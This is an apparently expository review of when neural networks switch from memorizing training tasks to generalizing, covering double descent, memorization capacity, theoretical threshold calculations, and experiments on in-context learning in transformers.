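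The same peak can appear as the dataset grows, because adding examples moves a network from having spare capacity to having too little. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English and found that, at some sizes, networks did worse when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. They also trained image classifiers on data with 20 per cent of the labels randomized, varying both network size and the number of examples. Test error was high where the networks could only just fit their data. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) shows the effect in a much simpler model by varying the number of examples while keeping the dimension fixed.

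If a sweep over dataset size N starts on the double descent ridge, test error drops quickly as N grows. This can look like a data threshold, even though a much smaller dataset might have done nearly as well. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data hurt when they stopped each run at its best checkpoint, so reporting both the best and the last checkpoint would help reveal this problem. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests that early stopping and the optimizer may be the reason.

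### From a parameter count to a dataset size

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity in bits. They trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens (the units of text a language model reads), each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and

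bits memorized = 64 × 11 × N − (bits needed to encode the data using the network's predictions)

As N grew, the number of bits memorized rose to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This limit was similar for networks with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so networks hardly used the extra precision to memorize more data.

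One of their networks had 8 layers, a width of 256, 6.86 million parameters and a measured capacity of 25.1 million bits. A random sequence of 64 tokens, at 11 bits each, carries 704 bits, so the network could store about 35,700 sequences, or 2.3 million tokens, roughly one token for every three parameters.

Real text is more predictable, so each token uses less of the network's capacity. Suppose a token carries 4 bits that a good general model of the language could not have predicted. A sequence then carries 256 bits, and the same network could store about 98,000 of them. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text, test loss worsened just before the dataset reached the network's capacity, as double descent predicts. It began to improve once the dataset passed that capacity, at around 100,000 sequences, with some variation by size. They call this improvement grokking, but it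 appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, so it is a data-axis transition.

These figures are rough. Gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data, so 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound on capacity. Song and Ye adapted the method to random answers in modular arithmetic and got only about 0.785 bits per parameter, which would cut the estimated dataset size almost fivefold. The limit can also be on something other than bits. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces one threshold in transformers trained on Markov chains to a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve.

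Exceeding capacity also doesn't guarantee generalization. The network can't store all the data, but it may store part of it and learn nothing general. Going by Raventós's argument about too few tasks, this could happen with data that repeat a short list of tasks. A network can also generalize well before its capacity is full, as the wider networks did in modular addition. An estimate of capacity is therefore useful for deciding where to look for a change, but it should not replace the sweep.

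### Scaling data and parameters together

Developers of large language models usually increase the training data and the number of parameters together. If an ability appears as models are scaled up this way, researchers can tell at what combination of data and parameters it appeared, but not whether the network needed more data, more parameters or both.

Suppose a network with P parameters trained on N tokens lacks an ability, and a network with 10P parameters trained on 10N tokens has it. Training the large network on the small dataset and the small network on the large one can help to separate the effects of data and model size. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, these two extra runs together use 20 per cent as much compute as the run with 10P parameters and 10N tokens.

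| Large network, small dataset | Small network, large dataset | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The extra data were needed |
| Succeeds | Fails | The extra parameters were needed |
| Fails | Fails | Both were needed |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Either was enough |

Modular addition is an example of the last row. Networks of width 32 trained on 3,000 pairs generalized only partly, but either doubling the width or adding 1,000 pairs was enough for near-perfect accuracy. Kirsch's transformers needed both enough tasks and a large enough model, as in the third row. Each corner needs several seeds and the same controls for training time as any other sweep over data.

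A diagonal sweep can also miss a boundary. Capacity grows in proportion to parameters, so if the dataset does too, their ratio stays the same. Morris and colleagues put current language models at 100 or more training tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter and the illustrative 4 bits per token, a network can store 0.9 tokens per parameter. Every model in a family trained at 100 tokens per parameter therefore gets about 110 times as much text as it can store. Any jump within the family would need a cause other than the whole corpus outgrowing the network's capacity.

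## Calculating where a threshold should fall

A sweep can take hundreds of training runs, and its result applies only to the settings the experimenter chose. In a few simplified problems, researchers can calculate the threshold from the properties of the data before training. Real networks violate the assumptions behind these calculations, so the exact numbers rarely apply to them. The calculations are more useful for showing which quantities a threshold should depend on, which helps researchers choose where to start a sweep and how to compare sweeps of different sizes.

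### A perceptron with binary weights

A perceptron is a single-layer network that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a *teacher-student* problem, one network (the teacher) labels N random examples, and a second network (the student) has to work out the teacher's rule from them. Since about 1990, physicists have studied the case where both networks are perceptrons and every weight is either +1 or −1. Simple counting gives an approximate threshold for this case.

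There are 2^d possible students, so choosing the right one takes d bits of information. Each label is +1 or −1 and provides at most one bit, so fewer than d examples can't be enough.

To find how many examples are certainly enough, consider the students that differ from the teacher in a fraction f of their weights. Their weight vectors make an angle θ with the teacher's, where cos θ = 1 − 2f, and they disagree with the teacher on a share θ/π of random examples. The chance that one of them fits all N training examples is therefore (1 − θ/π)^N. When d is large, there are about 2^(dH(f)) such students, where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f). The expected number that fit the whole training set is

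2^(dH(f)) × (1 − θ/π)^N

This number shrinks towards zero as d grows if N/d is larger than H(f) / −log₂(1 − θ/π).

| Share of weights that are wrong (f) | Share of new examples mislabelled | Examples per weight (N/d) that rule these students out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 14% | 1.28 |
| 15% | 25% | 1.45 |
| 25% | 33% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The right-hand column peaks at about 1.45. With more than 1.45 examples per weight, the teacher's weights are almost certainly the only ones that fit the training set, so any student that fits it labels every new example correctly. The true threshold could be lower, because a few unusual training sets that many students fit can inflate the average. It must lie between 1 and 1.45 examples per weight.

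The table also shows why the change is a jump. Students that are nearly right are ruled out early, because getting 1 per cent of the weights wrong changes 6 per cent of the answers. The last wrong students to be ruled out mislabel about a quarter of new examples, so the error drops from a substantial value straight to zero. This jump depends on the rule being one of a list of separate possibilities. If the weights could take any value, some students would be arbitrarily close to the teacher at every N, and the error would shrink gradually.

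The count shows which students remain possible given the data, but not how to find them. With d = 1,000 there are about 10³⁰¹ students, far too many to try one by one. A practical algorithm adjusts its weights step by step, and it may need more examples than the minimum or settle on a student that fits only most of the training set. A problem can therefore have one threshold above which the data determine the answer and a higher one above which a given algorithm finds it. Modular addition shows the same kind of difference between networks trained from scratch and networks retrained from a generalizing solution.

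More complicated students can have several thresholds. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2024/2025), Thériault analysed restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn the probability distribution of their training data. When the teacher's weights were correlated with each other, the student passed through several regimes as the training set grew, learning the weights in more detail in each one. A student larger than necessary matched the teacher with only some of its internal units.

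### Linear attention and the number of tasks

The same kind of calculation is possible for in-context regression, where the quantity of interest is the number of tasks, M. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a single attention layer without the normalization step and the feedforward layers of a full transformer. Apart from a minor term, this layer makes its prediction in two steps. It first forms a rough estimate of the hidden regression vector w from the K pairs in the prompt:

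u = (d/K) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The inputs are scaled so that u equals w on average, with some sampling noise. The layer multiplies u by a matrix Γ of about d² learned weights and predicts ŷ = x·(Γu) for a new input x. Finding the best Γ for a training set is a ridge regression problem with an exact solution, so Lu and colleagues could calculate the error instead of measuring it.

They found that the error depends on three ratios when d is large:

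- κ = M/d, the number of tasks per dimension
- a = K/d, the number of prompt examples per dimension
- τ = N/d², the number of training sequences per squared dimension

The number of examples in a prompt has to grow in proportion to d because w has d unknown entries. The number of tasks in the training set also has to grow in proportion to d, to show how the tasks spread over the d directions. The number of sequences has to grow with d² because Γ has d² weights.

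*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* contains an expression for the learned matrix that shows where the threshold in M comes from. When τ is above 1,

Γ ≈ R(R + σI)⁻¹, with R = (1/M) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ and σ = (1 + ρ)/a

where the wᵢ are the training tasks and ρ is the variance of the label noise. In a direction where the training tasks have an average squared size r, the layer keeps a share r/(r + σ) of its estimate and discards the rest. If M is smaller than d, the training tasks leave d − M directions empty. In those directions r is zero, so the layer discards everything the prompt reveals about them. With very long prompts σ is close to zero, and the layer keeps nearly everything in the other directions.

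A new task drawn evenly from all directions has a share 1 − M/d of its squared length in the discarded ones. The targets have a variance of about 1 in these units, so without label noise the layer's extra error on new tasks is 1 − κ. The result of Lu and colleagues for long prompts and large training sets includes the noise:

error on new tasks − error on training tasks = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) if κ < 1, and 0 if κ > 1

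The constant c depends on the ratio of τ to a. With d = 100 and no noise, the gap is 0.5 for 50 tasks, 0.1 for 90, and zero for any number above 100. The threshold at one task per dimension is therefore a kink, where the gap's steady decline stops, rather than a jump like the perceptron's.

Shorter prompts smooth out the kink. With one prompt example per dimension and ρ = 0.01, σ is 1.01, so the layer keeps only about half of its estimate even in a direction the training tasks cover well. For finite prompts and training sets, the gap falls steeply after about one task per dimension, then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tasks, as 1/κ.

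The theory also predicts where the double descent peak falls as the number of sequences, N, varies. Without a penalty on large weights, the error becomes infinite at τ = 1, where the training set has as many sequences as Γ has weights. With long prompts and many tasks, the error on new tasks is 1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) below the peak and ρτ/(τ − 1) above it. At ρ = 0.01, the error is 0.52 at τ = 0.5, 1.01 at τ = 0.99 and 0.02 at τ = 2, so in a sweep that started near the peak, doubling the data would reduce the error about fiftyfold.

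Lu and colleagues tested several architectures, including full transformers with up to three blocks, and found that the position of this peak scaled as d raised to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. They doubt that the peak matters for large language models, which rarely see the same example twice. They have not rigorously proved some steps in their derivation, though simulations match the formulas.

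### Why trained transformers need more tasks

Raventós and colleagues measured a threshold of about 16,000 tasks at d = 8, or roughly 2,000 tasks per dimension. As in linear attention, the threshold grew in proportion to d, but the constant was about 2,000 times larger.

The most likely reason is that linear attention cannot memorize. The memorizing predictor weights each training task by an exponential function of how badly it fits the prompt, and a single fixed matrix can't reproduce that. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) makes this point about the model of Lu and colleagues, and gives it as the reason the model never switches from generalizing to memorizing as the data grow. On this reading, one task per dimension is the point at which the training tasks are varied enough for linear attention to learn the general method, and two thousand per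 dimension is the point at which a transformer that could memorize the tasks stops doing so. Between the two, the tasks would be varied enough to teach ridge regression, but memorizing gives a lower training loss.

Lu and colleagues also trained a small transformer with two blocks and normal attention and feedforward layers, and its gap between new and training tasks closed slightly below one task per dimension. This network was not restricted to a fixed matrix, so the form of linear attention can't be the whole reason for the low threshold. But its layers were only d + 1 units wide, and it trained on 10d² sequences (4,000 at d = 20), compared with 128 million in the regression sweep. It may have been too small, or trained on too little data, to memorize. Training the small network on far more sequences, or the large one on far fewer, would help to decide between these explanations.

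### Counting directions instead of dimensions

The threshold scales with the number of dimensions d only if the tasks spread evenly over all of them. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* extends the calculation to tasks with any covariance, meaning any pattern of spread across directions. The matrix Γ depends on the tasks only through R, so the argument about empty directions still applies. If the task vectors all lie in an r-dimensional space, r tasks are enough to cover it, and the threshold for new tasks of the same kind should fall at M = r. For example, if d = 100 but the tasks vary in only 10 directions, the threshold would be about 10.

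In practice, tasks may vary a lot in some directions and a little in many others. The rank is then formally d, but the first few tasks cover most of the variation. The gap should therefore close gradually, and a threshold at d would not be very informative.

The calculated error also depends on the test tasks. It could rise as M grew when the test tasks lay mainly in directions where the training tasks varied little. When M was small, training on the test distribution could give a higher error than training on tasks concentrated in fewer directions. The formula's measure of mismatch between training and test tasks had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the errors of a two-layer transformer at d = 20. A standard measure of similarity that ignores the limited number of tasks reached only 0.39.

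The right unit for M, the number of tasks, also depends on the network. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies nonlinear tasks, where y is a curved function of w·x. One of its networks expands each input into D fixed nonlinear features before applying linear attention, and its error depends on the number of tasks per feature, M/D. The other applies attention to the raw inputs and learns the nonlinearity afterwards, and its error depends on the number of tasks per input dimension, M/d. If the fixed features include all the linear and quadratic ones, a 20-dimensional input has 229 features, so the natural unit for M is about 11 times larger for the first network on the same data. The paper's formulas come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they match simulations across a broad range of settings.

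### A topic model with a memorizing solution

Cagnetta and Christensen calculated when a network should generalize and when it should memorize in the urn experiment of Wurgaft and colleagues, where it can do either. Here the urns are M topics, and the types of ball are the V tokens in a vocabulary. Each topic is a list of V probabilities, one per token, drawn at random with every possible list equally likely. Each of the N training documents has L tokens, all drawn independently from one topic.

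The memorizing predictor needs about log M tokens to identify which of the M topics a document uses. Cagnetta and Christensen prefer to call this predictor "specialised", because it stores the topics and not the documents. The generalizing predictor is a counting rule. After t tokens, it gives each token the probability

(count + 1) / (t + V)

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a token that appeared three times in the first six would get a probability of 4/10. This is the best possible prediction for a topic the network has never seen.

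**How much data memorizing needs.** Suppose a learner estimates one topic's probabilities from m tokens. The estimate of a probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/m. Slightly wrong probabilities raise the loss by about half the sum of (error)²/p over the vocabulary, which averages to (V − 1)/(2m). The whole training set contains NL tokens, so each topic gets about m = NL/M of them, provided the documents are long enough to show which topic they belong to. Substituting this gives

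excess loss ≈ M(V − 1)/(2NL) ≈ MV/(2NL)

This is half the number of probabilities the learner has to store, divided by the number of training tokens. Cagnetta and Christensen prove the formula for the best possible learner when N is large, so no method can do better on average. Memorizing therefore becomes worthwhile once NL reaches about MV, which happens at N ≈ MV/L documents.

**How much data generalizing needs.** The counting rule is a linear map from V counts to V predictions, so a learner that has to discover it must estimate about V² numbers. By the same argument, its excess loss is about V²/(2NL). The rule is worth learning when this cost is smaller than G, the amount by which the rule improves on giving every token the same probability. This requires

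N > V²/(2LG)

The number of topics does not appear, because one rule serves them all.

**The threshold in M.** The network generalizes first if the second scale is smaller than the first, which happens when

M > V/(2G)

Cagnetta and Christensen trained a transformer with V = 32, M = 512 and L = 128. Their exact expression for the loss of the counting rule gives G ≈ 0.23 nats per token (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The generalizing solution should then appear at about 1,024/(2 × 128 × 0.23) ≈ 17 documents and the memorizing one at about 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents. There should be a clear period of generalization because 512 topics is well above the threshold of about 69. In the experiment, the loss on training topics and the loss on new topics fell together at first. With more documents, the loss on training topics kept falling while the loss on new topics rose.

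These figures are approximate scales, and the change is spread out around them. A set of 128 documents can contain at most 128 of the 512 topics, so no network trained on it could have memorized them all. The formula for excess loss doesn't apply at that size, because it gives 0.5 nats, more than the 0.41 nats that separate uniform guessing from knowing the topic exactly. It gives 0.05 nats at 1,280 documents and 0.005 at 12,800.

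### Testing the topic model on transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers with about 50,000 to 3 million parameters on different combinations of V, M and L. The curves of loss on the training topics were spread out when plotted against N, but fell onto one curve when plotted against NL/(MV), the number of training tokens per stored probability. That curve declined in proportion to 1/N, as predicted. The rise in loss on new topics also lined up on this axis. The early fall in loss lined up when they divided N by V²/(LG) instead, regardless of the number of topics. They fitted no constants to make the curves match, whereas Wurgaft's trade-off between loss and complexity needs three.

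This is good evidence that the theory has the right combinations of V, M and L. It is weaker evidence for constant factors such as the 2 in the formulas, because the curves would still coincide on a rescaled axis if every predicted scale were wrong by the same factor.

For every combination of settings, the group also searched over width, batch size, learning rate and length of training, and reported the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For the early fall in loss on new topics, they chose the checkpoint that did best on new topics. The theory therefore describes what a well-tuned network can reach with a given training set, and a sweep that uses the same hyperparameters throughout could find thresholds at different values.

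### What the topic model implies for a sweep

Most sweeps over M keep the amount of data fixed. Rearranging N ≈ MV/L gives the threshold that such a sweep should find:

M ≈ NL/V

With 10,000 documents of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, networks should memorize up to about 40,000 topics and generalize above that. Doubling the number of documents doubles the threshold. The limit V/(2G) shows only whether there is any amount of data at which the network generalizes first.

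This lower limit depends heavily on document length, because the counting rule has few tokens to count in a short document. For documents much longer than the vocabulary, G approaches 0.42 nats, and the limit is a little over one topic per token in the vocabulary. For very short ones, G is about 0.39(L − 1)/(2V). With V = 512, the limit is about 600 topics for very long documents and about 97,000 for documents of eight tokens. A threshold reported in M is therefore incomplete without the sequence length, which could change it more than a hundredfold.

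Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that generalization to new topics must eventually disappear as the training set grows, unless something limits the network's size or training. Limits on the network, the training procedure or both probably set the threshold in the regression sweep, which would explain why more data moved networks above that threshold towards the generalizing solution. Those networks had enough data to memorize the tasks. With 32,768 tasks, each regression vector appeared in about 3,900 sequences of 16 pairs, giving over 60,000 pairs from which to estimate eight numbers. A calculation based only on the data would have put the threshold far higher.

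In the topic model, too, a particular algorithm can need more data than the best possible learner. *Spectral methods*, a classical approach, recover topics from how often pairs or larger groups of tokens occur together. Cagnetta and Christensen estimate that the number of samples these methods need grows with M², where M is the number of topics, while the best possible learner needs a number of tokens proportional to M. Ten times as many topics would therefore require a hundred times as much data for a spectral method, but ten times as much for the best learner. The amount of data the transformers needed also grew in proportion to M, so in this problem training came close to the limit set by the data.

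The model leaves out much of what makes text hard to learn. Its tokens come in no particular order, every document has exactly one topic, all topics are equally common, and the topics have no built-in relation to one another. A language model could lower its loss by learning grammar or facts shared between topics, and the formula has no term for these. The theory also does not predict how many optimizer steps a network needs. The argument that the counting rule requires V² parameters assumes a learner that fits a linear map. Cagnetta and Christensen do not prove that a transformer behaves like one, although its early learning curves follow the predicted scale.

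## Testing what causes a threshold

A calculation can predict roughly where a threshold falls without showing why a particular network stops memorizing there. Researchers have proposed two causes, storage and speed. In the storage explanation, a network has room for a limited number of tasks, and beyond that number memorizing is no longer worthwhile. In the speed explanation, the network has room for every task, but it memorizes more slowly as the number of tasks grows, until the circuit that generalizes forms first.

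*Too Big to Think* (2025) makes the storage argument about arithmetic, arguing that small transformers learn the underlying rules because they can't store their training examples, while larger ones store the answers and rely on matching patterns. The speed argument applies even without a limit on storage. Once one circuit predicts most training examples correctly, training has little error left to reduce, so the other circuit hardly develops.

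The two explanations give different predictions for the threshold in M, the number of tasks.

| Change | If speed sets the threshold | If storage sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down only the generalizing circuit | It rises | It stays the same |
| Speed up only the memorizing circuit | It rises | It stays the same |
| Add storage without changing either speed | It stays the same | It rises |
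| Train for much longer | Networks above it may memorize later | Networks above it keep generalizing |

Enlarging the network changes both how much it can store and how fast it memorizes, so this test alone can't show which of the two causes a threshold. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that when transformers memorize random binary sequences, both the amount they can store and the rate at which they store it grow with the number of parameters. In modular arithmetic, Song and Ye found that their transformers took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs to memorize random answers, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the answers filled. At f = 0.5 this gives about 3,100 epochs. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the capacity, which halves f and cuts the time to about 190 epochs, making memorization 16 times as fast.

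Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, had this problem with transformers trained on Markov chains. When they made the network four times as wide, it needed about 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before, to use the generalizing solution. They saw no reason why a wider network would be less able to generalize, so they inferred that wider networks memorize sooner. But a wider network also has more parameters for storing chains, so the result fits both explanations.

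### Learning speed in a one-layer transformer

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used a task simple enough to separate the two. Before training, they made a fixed list of M items, each a set of 63 random numbers, and randomly labelled each item +1 or −1. Each pair of item and label counts as one task. A prompt showed K = 100 labelled items from the list, then repeated one of them without its label, and the network had to supply the missing label. As with the handwritten characters, the network could memorize the labels or copy the matching one from the prompt. They measured copying with prompts made of new items and memorization with prompts that left out the matching item.

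The network had one attention layer followed by a three-layer feedforward network. With far fewer than 10,000 pairs, it memorized the labels and never learned to copy. With far more, it copied instead of memorizing, and the switch between the two was sharp.

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model that adds the scores from two separate parts. The feedforward part receives only the final item, so it can only memorize. The attention head does the copying, and two numbers describe it: b, which sets how strongly it attends to a matching item, and a weight on its output. They assumed this separation instead of deriving it from the full transformer, but the model reproduced the sharp switch, the sudden onset of copying during training and its later disappearance.

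In this model, the feedforward part memorizes at its own pace until copying begins. The attention head does not have the same independence. It learns at a speed proportional to c/K, where c is the average probability that the feedforward part still gives to the wrong label. This starts at about 0.5 and falls towards zero as the feedforward part memorizes, so memorizing removes the error that the head needs in order to learn. The total available to the head by time t is

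I(t) = 2 ∫ c dt, from 0 to t

and copying begins when this total reaches

T ≈ K √(2π) e^(−b₀)

where b₀ is the value of b at the start of training. If every prompt contained new items, c would stay at 0.5 and I(t) would equal t, so T is the time the head would need without competition.

With a fixed list of items, if the feedforward part never finishes memorizing, I(t) grows without limit and copying always arrives eventually, which is the storage explanation. If it does finish, I(t) levels off, and copying arrives only if that ceiling is higher than T. Nguyen and Reddy trained feedforward networks in isolation with 500 to 50,000 pairs and found a finite ceiling over the whole range. The network therefore had room for at least five times as many pairs as it was memorizing at the threshold, so storage was not the limit.

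The ceiling grew as M to the power 0.7, which Nguyen and Reddy call a memorization scaling law. Setting it equal to T gives the threshold:

M* ∝ K^(1/0.7) × e^(−b₀/0.7)

Doubling K, the number of examples in the prompt, doubles the time the head needs and should raise the threshold by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. When the group varied K in the full transformer, the threshold rose as K^1.41, compared with the predicted K^1.43. The prediction came from feedforward networks trained alone and didn't use the transformer's own threshold.

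The formula also explains why networks near the threshold differ by seed. Lowering the starting value b₀ by 0.1 raises a network's threshold by about 15 per cent, so the same M can be above one seed's threshold and below another's. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds close to the threshold, at 9,666 pairs. Most networks either learned to copy fairly early or still had not after about 450,000 steps. The head's learning slows almost to a stop as the feedforward part finishes memorizing, so a head that has not learned to copy by then rarely does.

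A further experiment made it harder for the head to learn but kept the number of labels to store the same. When labels are drawn at random, the more common label in a prompt is slightly more likely to be the right answer, and this weak cue pushes the head's output weight in the right direction early on. Giving every prompt exactly 50 labels of each kind removed the cue. Many more networks then failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly, whereas it would not have moved if a storage limit had set it.

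These results are strong evidence that speed causes the threshold in this network, but the network's design favors that explanation. It memorizes and copies in different parts, and its feedforward part is large compared with the list it has to store. Nguyen and Reddy say that storage could still matter in other networks.

### Four solutions to the Markov-chain task

Park and colleagues' task can be used to test what causes a threshold in a network whose layers have to work together. Each Markov chain in the task moves between ten states, which are the symbols of the sequence. The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 chains before training, and each training sequence contained 512 states from one chain. They trained a two-layer transformer on new sequences at every step, as in the regression sweep.

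A network can solve the task in four ways. It can rely on the sequence alone or on stored chains, and in each case it can use either how often each state occurs or which state follows which.

| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predicts each state in proportion to its count so far | Predicts the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one |
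| Memorizing | Finds the stored chain with matching frequencies and applies its probabilities | Finds the stored chain with matching transitions and applies its probabilities |

Suppose the sequence so far is A, B, A, C, A, B, A. A model that predicts from state frequencies would give A the highest probability, because A makes up four of the seven states. A model that predicts from transitions would give B the highest probability, because B followed A two of the three times. Predicting from transitions works better on new chains, but identifying the stored chain by its transitions gives the lowest training loss.

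Park and colleagues used two tests to determine which solution a network had learned. First, they shuffled the states in a sequence, which preserves the frequencies but destroys the transitions, and measured how much the predictions changed. Second, they gave the network a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to a fresh random set. When they plotted the results by training steps and number of chains, the plot divided into four regions, or phases, one for each solution.

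The phase also depends on the number of states in each chain. When the group cut the number of states from ten to two, the network did not generalize even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, so 2,048 two-state chains have fewer probabilities to learn than 64 ten-state chains. Like the width experiment, this result fits both explanations, because less information is easier to store and quicker to learn.

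### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy used the same task in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* to find which parts of the network produce each solution and what determines which one it learns. Every network first learned to predict from frequencies. Networks trained on few chains then memorized them, using frequencies at first and gradually shifting to transitions. Networks trained on more than about 94 chains instead switched abruptly to the generalizing solution based on transitions.

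The two solutions based on transitions use different circuits. In the generalizing solution, the first attention layer passes each state's identity on to the next position. The second layer uses that information to find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what followed them. Researchers call this arrangement an *induction head*. In the memorizing solution, the second attention layer averages information over the whole sequence into a *task vector*, a compact summary that identifies the chain. A feedforward layer then converts this vector and the current state into a prediction. When the group inserted a task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was reading a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the chain the vector came from.

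At the lower threshold, 94 chains, the evidence favours speed. The induction head took about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, while memorizing slowed as chains were added. Of 64 seeds trained on 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others had none after 50,000 steps. Gibson and colleagues then changed the speed of each circuit in turn:

- They reduced the size of the updates to the part of the first attention layer that the induction head depends on. This left the network's computation and its storage unchanged, and the threshold roughly doubled.
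- They fed the true identity of the chain into the second feedforward layer, so the network no longer had to learn to recognize it. Memorizing became faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

It is hard to explain the first result by storage. The competing solution at this threshold uses frequencies and not the slowed part of attention, so the change should have affected only the generalizing circuit. The second result is less clean evidence, because a network that is told which chain it is seeing no longer has to represent the chain's identity. But it still had to store each chain's probabilities, which later experiments identified as the harder part.

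Above 94 chains, a network can generalize first and memorize afterwards. The group timed the interval between the appearance of the generalizing solution and the point at which training loss fell below what that solution can achieve, which requires memorizing. The interval grew with the number of chains approximately as

1 / (M₂ − M)²

with a fitted value for M₂ of about 7,000. By this power law, the interval is 36 times as long at 6,000 chains as at 1,000, and it becomes infinite at 7,000. The group takes this as an upper threshold above which the network never memorizes.

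They attribute the upper threshold to storage. To find out which part of the circuit limits storage, they built a smaller network that kept only the steps needed for memorizing, which encode pairs of neighbouring states, average them into a task vector and decode the result. The number of chains at which memorizing stopped being better than generalizing hardly depended on the depth of the encoder. It grew approximately exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to 100 numbers, and removing one layer from the decoder cut it tenfold. The limit therefore seems to be how many sets of probabilities the decoder can retrieve, although the experiment showed this only for the smaller network, not for the full transformer.

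Both explanations can therefore be true of the same network. With fewer than 94 chains, memorizing is faster and reaches a lower loss. Between 94 and about 7,000 chains, generalizing is faster but memorizing still reaches a lower loss, so the network generalizes for a while before it memorizes. With more chains than that, the network can't store enough for memorizing to reach the lower loss. A sweep whose runs stop soon after the induction head forms will give a threshold near 94, and longer runs will give higher thresholds, up to about 7,000.

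This also helps to interpret thresholds from other experiments. The crossing in the regression sweep is where extra training data stops favouring memorizing, so it is closer in meaning to the upper threshold than to the lower one. Nguyen and Reddy's experiment tested whether copying would appear at all, so their threshold corresponds to the lower one.

### Whether generalization lasts

Researchers disagree about whether generalization above a threshold is permanent. Raventós and colleagues conclude from their 2-million-step runs that it is, and the upper threshold in the Markov-chain task may explain why. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their urn experiment, networks trained on many urns drifted towards the memorizing predictor throughout training, following the S-shaped curve that their trade-off between loss and complexity predicts. Cagnetta and Christensen's topic model supports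 their view, but only for a learner with no limit on its size or training.

The evidence for permanence comes from finite runs of small networks, and the regression runs also had a decaying learning rate. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that training loss keeps declining gradually, so a network that seems to have settled might still memorize later. Their figure of 7,000 depends on the interval growing to infinity at that point, but a curve that only became very steep could look similar over the range they measured. The separate estimate of about 5,000 makes a real limit more likely, but it is also an extrapolation.

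The evidence against permanence has a similar gap. When training ended at 100,000 steps, Wurgaft's networks with the most tasks had moved only part of the way toward the memorizing predictor. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much the same whether the curve later reaches that predictor or levels off before it. The formula also contains no hard limit on storage, so it can't show whether a network would reach one.

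Part of the disagreement goes away once the size of the network is fixed. The claim that any sufficiently expressive network eventually memorizes assumes the network can be as large as the number of tasks requires, while the upper threshold applies to a network of fixed size. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider feedforward layers moved the boundary towards more memorizing, and that the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width. Gibson's decoder is also a feedforward layer, so both groups' results suggest that enlarging this layer raises the number of tasks at which generalization becomes permanent. The two groups still differ on whether a given transformer has a true limit. Training networks with a constant learning rate on several numbers of chains either side of 7,000 would test this more directly, although the runs just below 7,000 would have to be extremely long.

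Memorizing the tasks does not always end generalization. In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, memorizing continues after copying begins, but much more slowly. Copying survives if there is no penalty on the attention head's output weight, because that weight keeps growing. With a penalty on the head alone, the weight shrinks as memorized labels make copying unnecessary, and copying fades. In the experiment on handwritten characters, a penalty on large weights seemed to have the opposite effect. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty across a whole network acts on both the memorizing and copying circuits, which makes its net effect hard to predict.

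### Designing an intervention

To find what causes a threshold, an experimenter should change how fast one circuit forms and leave everything else alone. Scaling the updates to selected weights works well because the network can still represent the same solutions. The experimenter should then time both circuits again, with M well away from the threshold, to confirm that only one has changed speed. Sometimes a change to the data is enough, like the balanced labels in Nguyen and Reddy's prompts. To test for a storage limit, the experimenter should enlarge the part that stores the tasks, such as the decoder, and check that memorizing has not also become faster. If it has, either change could explain a higher threshold.

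Training networks from several seeds at each M can show whether those near the threshold split into two groups. If half the networks at some setting generalize, three seeds will all give the same result one time in four, while ten will do so about one time in 500. If only a tenth generalize, ten seeds will miss them all about 35 per cent of the time. The share of successful networks is therefore more useful to report than the average score. A race between circuits should produce a split, but a split does not prove there was a race, since any solution that training finds only from some starting weights can also produce one.

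Training loss did not reveal the transience in the handwritten-character experiment. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, the loss fell smoothly while the network changed from one solution to another. They detected the changes by fitting the network's predictions as a weighted average of the four solutions' predictions. Weights fitted on training chains alone also predicted when performance on new chains would improve or get worse.

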